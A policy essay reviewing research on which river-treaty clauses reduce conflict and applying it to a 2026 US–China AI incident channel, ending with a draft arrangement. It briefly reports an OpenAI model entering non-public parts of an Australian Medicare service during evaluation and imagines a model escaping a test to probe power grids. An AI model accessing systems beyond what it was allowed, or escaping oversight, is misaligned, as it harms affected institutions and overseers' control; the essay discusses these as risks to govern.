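Some treaty clauses are associated with fewer military disputes and more cooperation. But the effects are moderate, the studies disagree about several clauses, and their data generally end by 2008, long before the recent trouble on the Indus, the Ganges and the Rio Grande.

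### Four features and the risk of a military dispute

In *Weathering climate change*, Tir and Stinnett (2012) gave each of 315 river treaties signed since 1950 one point for each of four features: monitoring, a procedure for resolving conflicts, enforcement (a procedure for punishing violations), and delegation of authority to an international body such as a commission. They then followed every pair of members year by year up to 2000, which gave 6,620 "pair-years", and recorded whether the pair began a militarised dispute, in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against the other. They used a logit regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, to control for trade, alliances, distance, the balance of power and other influences on conflict.

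Treaties with more of the features had fewer disputes. The paper reports that having all four cut the chance of a dispute by 71%, but this looks like a miscalculation. Its coefficient of −0.173 means that each feature multiplies the odds of a dispute by about 0.84, so four features multiply them by 0.84⁴, or about 0.5. A second calculation in the same paper, for states with a typical amount of water, also gives a 50% cut.

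Suppose a pair of states with none of the four features has a 2% chance of starting a militarised dispute in any year. With all four, the chance would halve to about 1%. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one dispute would fall from about 45% to 26%.

That is a useful gain, but geography matters more. In the same model, having a clear upstream and downstream side multiplied the odds of a dispute by 2.3, which is more than the four features could offset. Tir and Stinnett also argue that the features help most where water is scarcest, cutting the risk by 56% there and by 37% where water is plentiful. That difference was not statistically reliable, so it may be due to chance.

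A bigger worry is that they counted disputes about anything, including borders and fishing, reasoning that quarrels over water sour relations in general. But Brochmann and Gleditsch (2012), in *Shared Rivers and Conflict*, argue that the link earlier studies found between sharing a river and low-level conflict is spurious and disappears with better data and better controls for geography. If Brochmann and Gleditsch are right, a river treaty has less conflict to prevent, and some of the halving probably comes from something else about the states with strong treaties.

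### Which clauses seem to help

Tir and Stinnett added the four features into one score, so their result doesn't show which ones a drafter should insist on. Two later studies examined the features separately.

Mitchell and Zawahri (2015), in *The effectiveness of treaty design in addressing water disputes*, studied which diplomatic disagreements over cross-border rivers turned military and which ones the states settled. Disagreements were least likely to turn military and most likely to be settled where treaties had clauses on information exchange or enforcement. States were also more likely to comply with the settlements they reached where treaties had enforcement clauses.

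*Climate Change, Conflict, and Cooperation* (Dinar, Katz and colleagues, 2014), a World Bank paper published in a journal the following year, measured cooperation over water. It averaged the scores of events in the Basins at Risk data for 1948–2001 for each pair of countries after they had signed a treaty. On the stretched scale it used, the mean was 54 and the standard deviation was 57. Of the 221 pairs with treaties, 141 had at least one relevant event.

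An enforcement clause added about 30 points to a pair's score, and so did a clause providing for side payments, shared benefits or issue linkage, which the study grouped together. Each past militarised dispute subtracted 2.6 points, so by these estimates either clause offsets eleven past disputes. That is too optimistic for India and Pakistan, because the model assumes that a clause adds the same number of points however hostile the pair is.

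| Clause | Mitchell and Zawahri: settling river disputes | Dinar and colleagues: cooperation after signing |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Helps | Helps |
| Information exchange or monitoring | Information exchange helps | No clear effect of monitoring |
| Side payments, shared benefits or linkage | Not among the clauses tested | Helps |
| Procedure for droughts and floods | Not among the clauses tested | Probably helps |
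| Conflict resolution | Not among the most effective | Goes with less cooperation |
| Commission or basin organisation | More military disputes, but more negotiated agreements | No clear effect |

States that expect to quarrel have the most reason to write a dispute procedure or set up a commission, so the poor results for both may reflect quarrels that the drafters already expected. Commissions are also nearly impossible to test in the second study, because 96% of its pairs had one.

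Enforcement appears to help in both studies, but the researchers may not mean the same thing by it. Tir and Stinnett found enforcement clauses in only 7% of their treaties, while Dinar and colleagues recorded them for 43% of their pairs. Some of the gap may arise because a treaty with many members produces many pairs, but the gap is large enough to make the agreement between the studies less reassuring.

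The second study also compared ways of dividing water. It presents a rule that is both specific and flexible, such as a percentage of the flow, as the best for cooperation, but this is true only in comparison with other rules. Adding up its coefficients puts treaties with a percentage rule about 20 points below treaties with no allocation rule. Treaties with a vague rule, such as a duty to consult, are 27 points below that baseline, and treaties with a rigid rule, such as a fixed volume, are 62 below. Treaties that divide no water probably deal with easier subjects, which would explain why they do best. The practical lesson is to avoid fixing a volume regardless of the river's flow.

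More recent work has not settled these disagreements. In a 2025 study of three river commissions, Zawahri and colleagues conclude that earlier research is inconclusive about how such bodies manage conflict, largely because scholars define effectiveness differently. Their comparison helps trace how a dispute unfolds, but three commissions are too few to measure the effect of a treaty clause.

### Whether officials can carry the treaty out

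A treaty can limit how much water a country takes, but that country's officials have to stop farmers from pumping more. In *International agreement design and the moderating role of domestic bureaucratic quality*, Karreth and Tir (2018) tested whether strong treaty clauses need a capable civil service to work. They used a commercial risk rating of officials' training and protection from political pressure, and gave each pair of countries the lower of its two scores. Their data cover 11,197 pair-years from 1984 to 2006, including pairs of river neighbours with no treaty.

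This table shows the chance that a pair had at least one cooperative event over water in a given year. The 5% figure follows from the paper's coefficients, though the paper doesn't state it.

| | None of the four features | All four features |
|---|---|---|
| Both civil services strong | 7% | Over 25% |
| At least one weak | About 5% | 14% |

Out of 100 pairs with strong civil services, about 18 more would cooperate in a given year if their treaties had all four features. If either side's civil service were weak, about 9 more would. Karreth and Tir cite Israel, which raised water prices and watched consumption closely so it could deliver the water it owed Jordan. They rate the Indian and Pakistani civil services as weaker.

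The contrast is less firm than it looks. In relative terms, cooperation nearly tripled even for the weaker pairs. The difference was also not statistically significant in the version of the model that produced these percentages, although it was in another version that used average levels of cooperation. Because pairs without a treaty count as having no treaty features, the figures mix the effect of good clauses with the effect of having any treaty.

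### Why the results predict so little

Conflict over rivers is rare, which makes it hard to study statistically. In *Basins at Risk – Predicting International River Basin Conflict and Cooperation* (2014), Bernauer and Böhmelt counted each pair of states on one river in one year as a case. They found 445 mostly cooperative cases between 1997 and 2004 and only 31 mostly conflictive ones. With so few conflictive cases, a handful of them can change an estimate.

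Bernauer and Böhmelt also warn that a statistically significant pattern in old data may not hold for new cases. Their models identified 44 basins at risk of conflict, only six of which were among the 29 on the original Basins at Risk list. The Indus was on both lists, but the models also classed it as likely to be cooperative, and the paper suggested that cooperation there might grow. Eleven years later India suspended the Indus treaty. This is a reason to be cautious about using such models to predict what will happen on a particular river, though it doesn't directly test treaty design, because the models didn't include treaties as a predictor.

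Conditions may also have changed since the period the data cover. New Security Beat reports that Egypt left the Nile Basin Initiative in 2010, Kyrgyzstan froze its membership of the Aral Sea fund in 2016, and Guinea briefly withdrew from the Senegal River organisation in 2023. If such exits have become more common, estimates from earlier decades will overstate how effective the clauses are now.

### How friendly states can make a treaty look good

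The selection effect is the most serious problem for all of this research, and a small example shows how large it can be. Suppose 100 pairs of states share rivers, and half of the pairs are friendly and half are hostile. Over ten years, 10% of the friendly pairs and 40% of the hostile pairs clash, and treaties make no difference. Forty of the friendly pairs sign a treaty, but only 10 of the hostile pairs do.

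| | Friendly pairs | Hostile pairs | Expected clashes | Share that clash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a treaty | 40 | 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 16% |
| Without a treaty | 10 | 40 | 1 + 16 = 17 | 34% |

The treaties had no effect on the risk, yet they seem to halve it, which is about the effect Tir and Stinnett found.

Selection can also hide a real benefit. Suppose treaties halve the risk of a clash, but hostile pairs feel a greater need for them, so 40 hostile and 10 friendly pairs sign. The expected number of clashes is then 8.5 among the 50 pairs that signed (17%) and 8 among the 50 that did not (16%). A researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that treaties do not reduce the risk.

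*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen*, an article on treaty compliance in general, puts the test as a question about what would have happened otherwise. A treaty constrains a state only if the state would have complied less without signing. Since nobody can observe that, researchers use substitutes:

- **Comparing similar states.** Brochmann (2012), in *Signing River Treaties*, covered all international basins from 1948 to 1999 and found that signing a treaty led to more cooperation over water. The model allowed for years of peace, alliances and power, among other things. This removes the part of selection that comes from measured differences, but it can't remove a private decision by two leaders to get along.
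- **Comparing before and after.** Dinar, Katz and colleagues (2016), in *Climate Change and Water Variability*, separated the years before a pair's first treaty from the years after it, and did not count the signing itself as cooperation. Having a treaty made a difference in only two of their four models, and the evidence was weak in both. The number of treaties a pair had signed gave a steadier result, though states that already cooperate well may simply sign more of them.
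- **Modelling the choice of treaty.** Tir and Stinnett studied only pairs that had signed something, so their problem is which states accept strong clauses. They report that the effect remained when they modelled that choice and the later disputes together. Such models work well only if something affects the choice of clauses without also affecting conflict, which is hard to find.

Tir and Stinnett also argue that selection probably works against their result, because states write stronger treaties where water is scarce and disputes are likelier. This argument is reasonable but limited, because water scarcity isn't the same as hostility between states. Two friendly states with little water also have good reason to write a careful treaty.

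The estimates may leave out the hardest cases. *Why are there so few basin-wide treaties?* (Dinar, De Stefano and colleagues, 2019) finds that only 13% of basins shared by three or more states have a treaty that includes them all, and that such treaties are less likely where one state dominates. The estimates are therefore least informative about rivers like the Mekong, where the dominant state has not joined the treaty.

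### Treaties that ask for very little

States can comply perfectly with a treaty that has no effect on their behavior. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply because they promised little more than they would have done anyway. They define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. *Governing international freshwater resources* (Zawahri, Dinar and Nigatu, 2014) applies this definition to rivers.

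Suppose a treaty limits a state to 10 units of water a year, but the state has pumps for only 8. It will comply every year, and the treaty will look successful, at least until the state buys more pumps. In the repeated game, the payoff from cheating (T) was hardly above the payoff from cooperating (R), so the state had little temptation to break the treaty, whatever its clauses. India's restraint on the western rivers looks partly like this, since India never built all the storage the Indus Waters Treaty allowed.

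The argument is a reason for caution about compliance figures, but it doesn't show that river treaties are always shallow. The best way to answer it is to look at what states do to the river. Olmstead and Sigman (2015), in *Damming the Commons*, mapped major dams around the world and found more of them in areas some distance upstream of a foreign country, as one would expect if governments care less about harm to foreigners. They found some evidence that water treaties and international financing reduce this tendency. An older study of water quality between 1979 and 1990, *Do Regional Environmental Agreements*, found that more specific treaties had a larger effect on pollution. Both results suggest that treaties can change behaviour, and the second suggests that general promises change it less.

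Counting a treaty's clauses can also misstate how deep the cooperation is. Zawahri, Dinar and Nigatu found that treaties between two states tend to allow deeper cooperation with fewer institutions. They had expected this because two states can detect and punish cheating more easily than ten can. A short bilateral treaty may therefore require a lot of its parties and still score low in studies that add up features.

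### Whether more cooperation is always better

Most of these studies treat cooperation as the goal. Mark Zeitoun and Naho Mirumachi object that conflict and cooperation usually exist side by side on the same river, so a single scale from one to the other is misleading. The Indus, for example, appeared on Bernauer and Böhmelt's lists for both conflict and cooperation. On a single scale, a year with one friendly agreement and one equally hostile act averages zero, the same score Karreth and Tir gave to a year in which nothing happened.

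The objection also concerns fairness, because a treaty that survives may be preserving a bad deal. The Basins at Risk scale gives a new water treaty +6 whether or not its terms are fair, and a count of cooperative events would make the Israeli–Palestinian water committee look excellent for its 176 meetings.

Dinar and colleagues replied to the first point by rerunning their models, once with only the cooperative events and once with only the conflictive ones. The results were much the same, so mixing the two on one scale probably didn't produce their findings. The reruns don't address the point about fairness, because the events don't show who got the better deal, however they are grouped.

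A better reply draws on Fearon's point that a weak state may do even worse without a deal. That is often true, and a reason not to treat the end of a bad treaty as progress. But it shows only that the treaty is better than the worst alternative. A drafter who wants an agreement to last should also check what each side gets from it, because a side that has put up with bad terms will probably want out once it becomes stronger.

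### A checklist with grades

Treaty design probably reduces the risk of conflict, and a reasonable guess is that a full set of clauses at most halves that risk on an average river. There is no good estimate for enemies in particular. In the grades below, "moderate" means that at least two kinds of evidence point the same way, and "weak" means that only one study supports the claim or that the findings conflict. No feature is graded "strong", which would require consistent results from studies that dealt convincingly with selection.

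| Feature to include | Grade | Main evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated penalty for violations | Moderate | Helps in both studies that tested it separately | Researchers may be counting different things |
| Regular exchange of data | Moderate | Fewer river disputes turn military; the Danube alarm worked | Monitoring clauses had no clear effect on cooperation |
| Side payments or shared benefits | Moderate | Higher cooperation scores; the Indus and Senegal agreements | The incentive can end with the money |
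| A specific allocation rule that adjusts to the flow | Weak | Does much better than a fixed volume in one study | Only slightly better than a vague rule in the same study |
| A procedure for droughts and floods | Weak | Higher cooperation scores in one study | The result could be chance |
| A standing commission | Weak | More negotiated agreements | Also goes with more military disputes |
| A dispute ladder | Weak | Settled Baglihar and Kishenganga | Goes with less cooperation, perhaps because of selection |

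## What the United States and China have agreed on AI, and how far AI resembles a river

The United States and China have the beginnings of perhaps three of those seven features for AI: regular talks, an exchange of information and a procedure for emergencies. They have no penalties, side payments, allocation rule or series of steps for settling disputes. They have not published a signed text, so outsiders have to rely on each government's account of the agreement, and the two accounts don't always match.

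### From Lima to Shenzhen

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, in November 2024. Both governments said afterwards that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise required little of either government, since neither had proposed giving that decision to a machine and neither gained any way to check on the other. But it was specific, and both sides described it in the same way.

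AI risk had become more urgent by the time Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The American company Anthropic had just made a limited release of Mythos, a model that raised fears of AI-driven cyberattacks. In DigiChina's collection of specialist comments on the summit, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee writes that China at first treated Mythos as American hype or an excuse to restrict Chinese access. Later it began to worry that American firms would have powerful hacking tools while Chinese telecom networks stayed exposed. Lee thought this gave China a real reason to support a protocol on misuse and crisis communication. Another contributor, Paul Triolo, was still calling for a proper dialogue on frontier AI after the summit.

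The May summit also gave reason for caution about announcements from only one side. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) notes that the White House claimed agreement on Iran's and North Korea's nuclear weapons, and that Chinese statements affirmed neither.

AI came up again on 20 September, during trade talks in New York between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit on 23 September. By 26 September both governments had announced a regular dialogue on AI and an incident channel, a direct line for alerting each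 other to serious AI incidents.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the United States expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

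| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks (September) | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange (September) | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel (September) | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Work expected (November) | Testing before release, human command, prompt alerts | Risks and benefits, with no list of tasks |
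| Human control (Shenzhen) | Humans involved in military decisions | AI always under human control |

The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese list from the September talks, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. So far this looks like a difference in labels. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because it makes intelligence sound "fake". The difference could matter later if American officials decide that an incident with an ordinary model is not an "SI incident" and so doesn't require a warning.

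The difference between the accounts of Shenzhen matters more. Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's version but much more general.

Bessent also described the agreement in two different ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first wording would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the order to start an operation. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding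 will work. The 2024 promise covered far less, but its meaning was clearer.

Trump and Xi have one more meeting planned for 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. Trump has said Xi will attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). The G20 is unlikely to do much about AI, since the United States has asked it not to govern the technology. The two leaders could still settle details of the incident channel between themselves, though they also have tariffs to discuss.

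### What nobody has settled

An incident channel needs a rule for when to use it, and the two governments have not published one. In September, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes (2026) reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* that the governments had still not said what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the line, or what either side should do after an alert.

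An incident in June 2026 shows how much depends on the threshold. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of a statistics service run by Australia's Medicare system. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The incident probably falls below the threshold the American side proposed, a threat to national security, but it is clearly above one that covers any model entering a foreign system without permission. The Danube countries avoid arguments over which incidents qualify by publishing their thresholds in advance.

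Bessent described the channel as a way for each country to warn the other promptly about incidents involving "its models", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). But if criminals in a third country misuse a Chinese model that anyone can download, it is not obvious whether China has to report the misuse, or whether China would know about it.

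Agreeing on what each side must do after an alert is harder than agreeing on the threshold for sending one. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries have no common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Suppose an American model escapes a test and starts probing Chinese power companies. A call from Washington would help only if the Chinese official who answered believed it and could reach the people defending the grid. An official who didn't believe it could take the call as cover for a deliberate operation.

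It is also unclear whether the new dialogue has met as a separate body. Both governments promised a "next" exchange in or by November, which suggests that they counted the New York trade talks as an earlier one. By 17 November they had not announced a separate date, and they may have counted the Shenzhen summit as the next one. Without a written schedule like the Indus commission's, a missed meeting would be hard to notice.

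The arrangement also depends heavily on two people. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), but Trump's term ends in January 2029. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, sees the September emphasis on working-level talks as an effort to make stability more durable (quoted in ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, similarly want the two governments to get used to talking before a crisis starts. The Indus commissioners met during the diplomatic freeze of 2022, which supports this view. But as far as outsiders know, the officials on the incident channel don't yet have permanent posts or a written duty to meet.

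### The quarrel over chips

Developers train frontier models on large numbers of specialised chips. The best chips come from Nvidia, an American company whose most advanced designs are made in Taiwan. The United States restricts which of these chips China can buy. In 2026 the most advanced chip China could buy was the H200, which Bessent calls Nvidia's second tier, and buyers needed a licence.

China was slow to buy even those chips. According to DigiChina's specialists, Chinese AI firms wanted them, but the government held up purchases because some officials feared China would come to depend on American technology. In November Bessent still described "a paucity of orders" for the H200. He thought China was probably many years behind with its own chips.

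On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls again. The new restrictions also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies could rent computing power they could not buy. Bessent defended them by arguing that American AI labs had to keep their lead because that was the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

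China can apply pressure too, because it produces most of the world's refined rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. It restricted exports of them in 2025 in response to American tariffs. A truce in the trade war lasts only until 10 January 2027. Triolo argues that both governments have gone too far in using supply chains as weapons, because every new control invites retaliation and harms companies on both sides.

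The chip restrictions did not stop the Shenzhen meeting, or the understanding on military AI that Bessent says came out of it. That is mildly encouraging, but it was a very easy test, because both leaders wanted the summit for other reasons and the AI arrangements did not yet require anyone to do anything. China's flood-data accord with India failed a harder test in 2017.

A greater worry is that Bessent, who runs the AI talks, is also the main American trade negotiator, and the two subjects have been discussed together since September at the latest. This helps AI get attention from people with authority. But if the truce collapses, either government could cancel the AI dialogue along with everything else to show its anger, as India did when it suspended its water treaty over terrorism. A crisis over Taiwan is a bigger danger, because it would disrupt the chip supply and the talks at the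 same time. Xi warned Trump in Shenzhen that the United States must handle the Taiwan issue properly to avoid serious upheaval.

### Testing the comparison with a river

River treaties are useful evidence about a US–China arrangement on AI risk only if frontier AI shares the properties of rivers that kept those treaties going. It clearly shares one of six such properties.

| Property of a shared river | Does frontier AI have it? | What the river lesson loses |
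|---|---|---|
| Fixed geography | Partly | A fixed list of parties who can't leave |
| A flow both sides can measure | Not yet | Limits that a gauge can check |
| Slow construction | Only for data centres and chip factories | Years to respond before a violation does much harm |
| A clear upstream state | No | One-sided dependence, which is mostly a good thing to lose |
| Government ownership or control of the works | Mostly no | A government's power to keep its own promise |
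| Harm that crosses borders | Yes | Nothing |

**Slow construction** is probably the biggest advantage lost in moving from rivers to AI. India suspended the Indus treaty long before it could build the dams needed to stop the rivers, which gives both governments time to calm down. An AI developer can copy a finished model in hours. Data centres take much longer to build and are visible from space, so outsiders can watch for new capacity, but they can't see what a company is training inside. If a government left an AI agreement in anger, it might be able to break the terms the same week.

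The lack of **a measurable flow** matters nearly as much. No unit measures how dangerous a model is the way the acre-foot measures water. Governments can count chips, but developers keep getting more capable models from the same number of chips, so a fixed limit on chips would allow more danger each year. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described could in time produce something like a shared measure. Until then, the two countries can't sensibly write a precise, adjustable limit like the one in the Ganges treaty.

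Companies, rather than governments, build most frontier models. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that they were slowing some of their own development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The American government can't warn China about an incident that a company hasn't reported to it, and it can't promise restraint on behalf of companies without laws to back that up. Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails. China seems to have more control over its companies, given that it held back chips its own firms wanted. AI differs from rivers here in degree, since Mexico also struggles to make its farmers leave enough water for Texas. Karreth and Tir's finding that good treaty clauses help more when both countries have capable civil services may therefore apply quite well to AI.

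**Geography** is less fixed for AI than for a river. India can't leave the Indus basin, but an AI company can rent computing power in another country, which is why the November chip rule covers overseas data centres. A third country could also become a leading developer. The United States and China will presumably remain the two most important developers for some years, so an agreement between them is worth having, but it could cover less of the danger over time.

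AI has no clear upstream state, which helps cooperation. A dangerous model could come from either country and hurt the other, so AI is more like a river that forms a border than one that crosses it. Neither country is in the position of upstream India, which loses almost nothing when cooperation ends. Each country is also upstream in part of the supply chain, the United States in chips and China in rare earths.

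States on a border river can retaliate in kind, but it is hard to imagine a government releasing a dangerous model to punish the other for failing to send a warning. It could stop sending its own warnings, which would leave both sides less safe, or retaliate over chips or minerals, which would make AI safety part of the trade war.

That leaves **harm that crosses borders**. The Medicare incident did little or no known damage, but it shows how easily a problem in an American company's test can reach a government system on another continent. Harm carried by a river at least reaches only the people who live downstream. There is much less evidence for a cross-border catastrophe. The analysts who spoke to ABC News agreed that out-of-control AI would threaten both powers, but disagreed about how likely it is.

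### Flood warning or water allocation

The property of shared rivers that also holds for AI is shared harm, so flood and accident warnings look like a better model for AI than treaties that divide water. The two governments seem to share this view, because they have agreed on a warning line and have not tried to divide anything between them. The American chip controls are a kind of allocation, but the United States sets it alone and China has not accepted it.

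Warnings also don't depend on several properties that rivers have and AI lacks. Reporting that a model has broken into a hospital network doesn't require measuring the model's total danger or agreeing on who is upstream. Flood warnings tend to outlast other exchanges when relations are bad, as India's warnings to Pakistan did.

There are good reasons to doubt the match, though:

- **A flood warning reveals very little.** An AI warning may tell a rival what your best model can do, or which weakness in widely used software it has just found. A government could reasonably want to fix its own systems before it told anyone.
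- **Water is slow and obeys known rules.** A forecaster upstream can often give hours or days of notice. A cyberattack can spread in minutes, and the developer may be the last to notice that its model is responsible.
- **Everyone knows what to do about a flood.** They move people uphill and close the water intakes. LaRoche's point is that no such common response exists for AI.
- **A flood is usually nobody's fault.** An AI incident always has a developer behind it, so a warning is closer to a confession.

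The last objection applies to flood warnings but much less to the Danube's alarm, because its fixed thresholds let officials report a company's spill without admitting fault. But the Danube countries mostly get along, unlike the United States and China.

A more basic criticism is that a warning line doesn't address the main problem, because it neither makes models safer nor slows anyone down, just as a flood siren does nothing about the dam. It is shallow, in the sense that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom used for treaties. That description seems fair, and the limitation seems acceptable in a first agreement, as long as nobody cites the warning line as proof that the two countries have AI risk under control.

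Water allocation agreements still show what to avoid. Any later deal to limit AI training should avoid five-year averaging, as used on the Rio Grande, and a fixed end date with nothing to follow it, as in the Ganges treaty.

### The lead and the shared danger

Some American officials and executives think a deal with China would give up an advantage the United States needs to keep. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced his company's slowdown, he also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a serious security risk. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports.

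China has a version of the same fear, that an agreement to slow down could freeze it in second place if the United States is ahead. Lee writes that Beijing sees AI agents, meaning models that act on their own, as a chance to leap forward.

Those on the other side think that both countries face the same danger and so have a reason to cooperate. An extinction-level accident would kill Chinese and Americans alike, and terrorists could use AI against either country. Triolo suggests that the United States should at least consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of AI, so that both can harden their power grids and hospitals. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University takes a middle position. She told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's competitive value makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

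The model of the two equal states helps clarify the disagreement. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, each state complies if its δ is at least 0.5, assuming the other side can punish cheating afterwards. Suppose instead that one year of cheating on an AI limit has a chance q of winning a lasting lead that is worth 5 a year and that the other side can't undo. The cheating state's average payoff in later years rises from 1 to 1 + 4q, and the threshold for δ becomes 0.5/(1−q).

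| Chance that cheating wins a lasting lead | Lowest δ at which a state complies |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.63 |
| 40% | 0.83 |
| 50% or more | None is high enough |

A state has almost no chance of winning a shared river such as the Ganges for good in one season. If governments believe that one of them could win at AI that quickly and permanently, an agreement to slow down together will not hold, however patient they are.

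Shared danger, by contrast, reduces the incentive to cheat. Suppose the cheat's rushed development adds a 2% chance of a disaster that would set it back by 100. That lowers the value of cheating in the first year by 2, which cancels the immediate gain. Even a 40% chance of a lasting lead would then not justify cheating.

So a good part of the argument depends on the chance of a decisive lead and the extra risk of disaster from racing for it. Nobody knows either, so a government will act on its own guess. The danger also falls only if both countries hold back, so a government that expects its rival to race anyway gains much less safety from restraint and has more reason to seek the lead. Shared danger is therefore probably not enough by itself for a deal that limits development, at least until each side can see what the other is doing.

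The argument about the lead is weak when applied to the incident channel. Telling China that a model has escaped a test would embarrass the United States somewhat and perhaps reveal a little information, but keeping quiet seems unlikely to help it win the race. Bessent, who wants both the chip controls and the lead, said that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) finds no change in the underlying rivalry after the May summit, but still expects engagement to focus partly on limiting risks. People who disagree about almost everything else in China policy can therefore support the channel.

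Sharing test methods is a harder case. The other side can learn what to look for from a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon, and a government might learn more from its rival's tests than it gives away. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that don't reveal sensitive details, and warns that distrust could hinder even those.

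## Drafting a US–China arrangement on frontier AI risk

Other analysts share Chan's preference for starting small but disagree about how small. Their proposals range from informal talks between experts to a worldwide ban on large training runs. The draft below is near the cautious end. It gives written duties to the incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026, and adds some protections that river treaties had or should have had.

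### The proposals on offer

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) makes the most modest proposal. Government experts from the two countries would exchange methods of testing models and reducing risk, without a treaty or bargaining. Each country would adopt the safeguards it thought worthwhile, whatever the other did. Chip controls, pressure over openly released models and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda.

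Two proposals from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, go a little further. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh describe a voluntary, civilian-run line for factual notices about urgent incidents. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose standing talks modelled on the two militaries' talks on safety at sea. There, officials would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set procedures for notices and review incidents afterwards.

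The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes that the two governments also discuss slowing frontier AI development. They would define what counts as a "genuine security threat" serious enough to require a slowdown. The phrase comes from China's state broadcaster, which wanted to distinguish such threats from ordinary competition.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They propose that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a level several existing models have passed, and monitor those above 10²². They accept that the political will for this doesn't exist yet.

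If they are right about the danger, a warning line is far from enough. But Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether states can check it. A ban on training needs far more checking than a promise to send a warning, so the draft leaves out the ban.

Two other papers help with particular clauses. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tests rules for reporting AI incidents on ten cases. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how such agreements should end.

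### The draft in plain words

1. **Scope.** The arrangement covers sudden AI incidents that could do serious harm across a border. It doesn't limit what either country may build, and it doesn't cover chip controls, trade or deliberate attacks by a government.
2. **Alerts.** Each country runs an alert centre day and night. The centre must warn the other country within two hours of learning that:
   - a listed developer's model has given someone serious help towards a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon;
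   - someone has stolen a listed developer's model;
   - a listed developer has lost control of a model, even briefly;
   - an AI agent of any kind has entered an essential system in the other country, such as a hospital or power grid, without permission.

A fuller report follows within 72 hours. Either centre may ask about a suspected incident, and the other must answer within twelve hours, even if it doesn't know yet. Sending an alert is not an admission of fault. The centres exchange an unannounced test message every month.
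3. **Commission.** Each country gives an engineer a permanent post as commissioner, alongside a senior official who can reach the national leader's office. They meet every three months on dates fixed a year ahead, and within three days if either country asks. A neutral secretary publishes who attended and whether both centres answered the monthly test.
4. **Data.** Every quarter the commissioners exchange counts of incidents and near misses, and descriptions of how their countries test models. From the third year they also exchange the power capacity of their largest AI data centres.
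5. **Disputes.** The commissioners have 14 days to settle a question. If they can't, a gatekeeper whom both governments chose in advance has ten days to send it to three engineers if it is factual, or otherwise to two named ministers. The engineers report within 60 days. Their findings aren't binding, but the secretary publishes any finding that a country knowingly withheld an alert.
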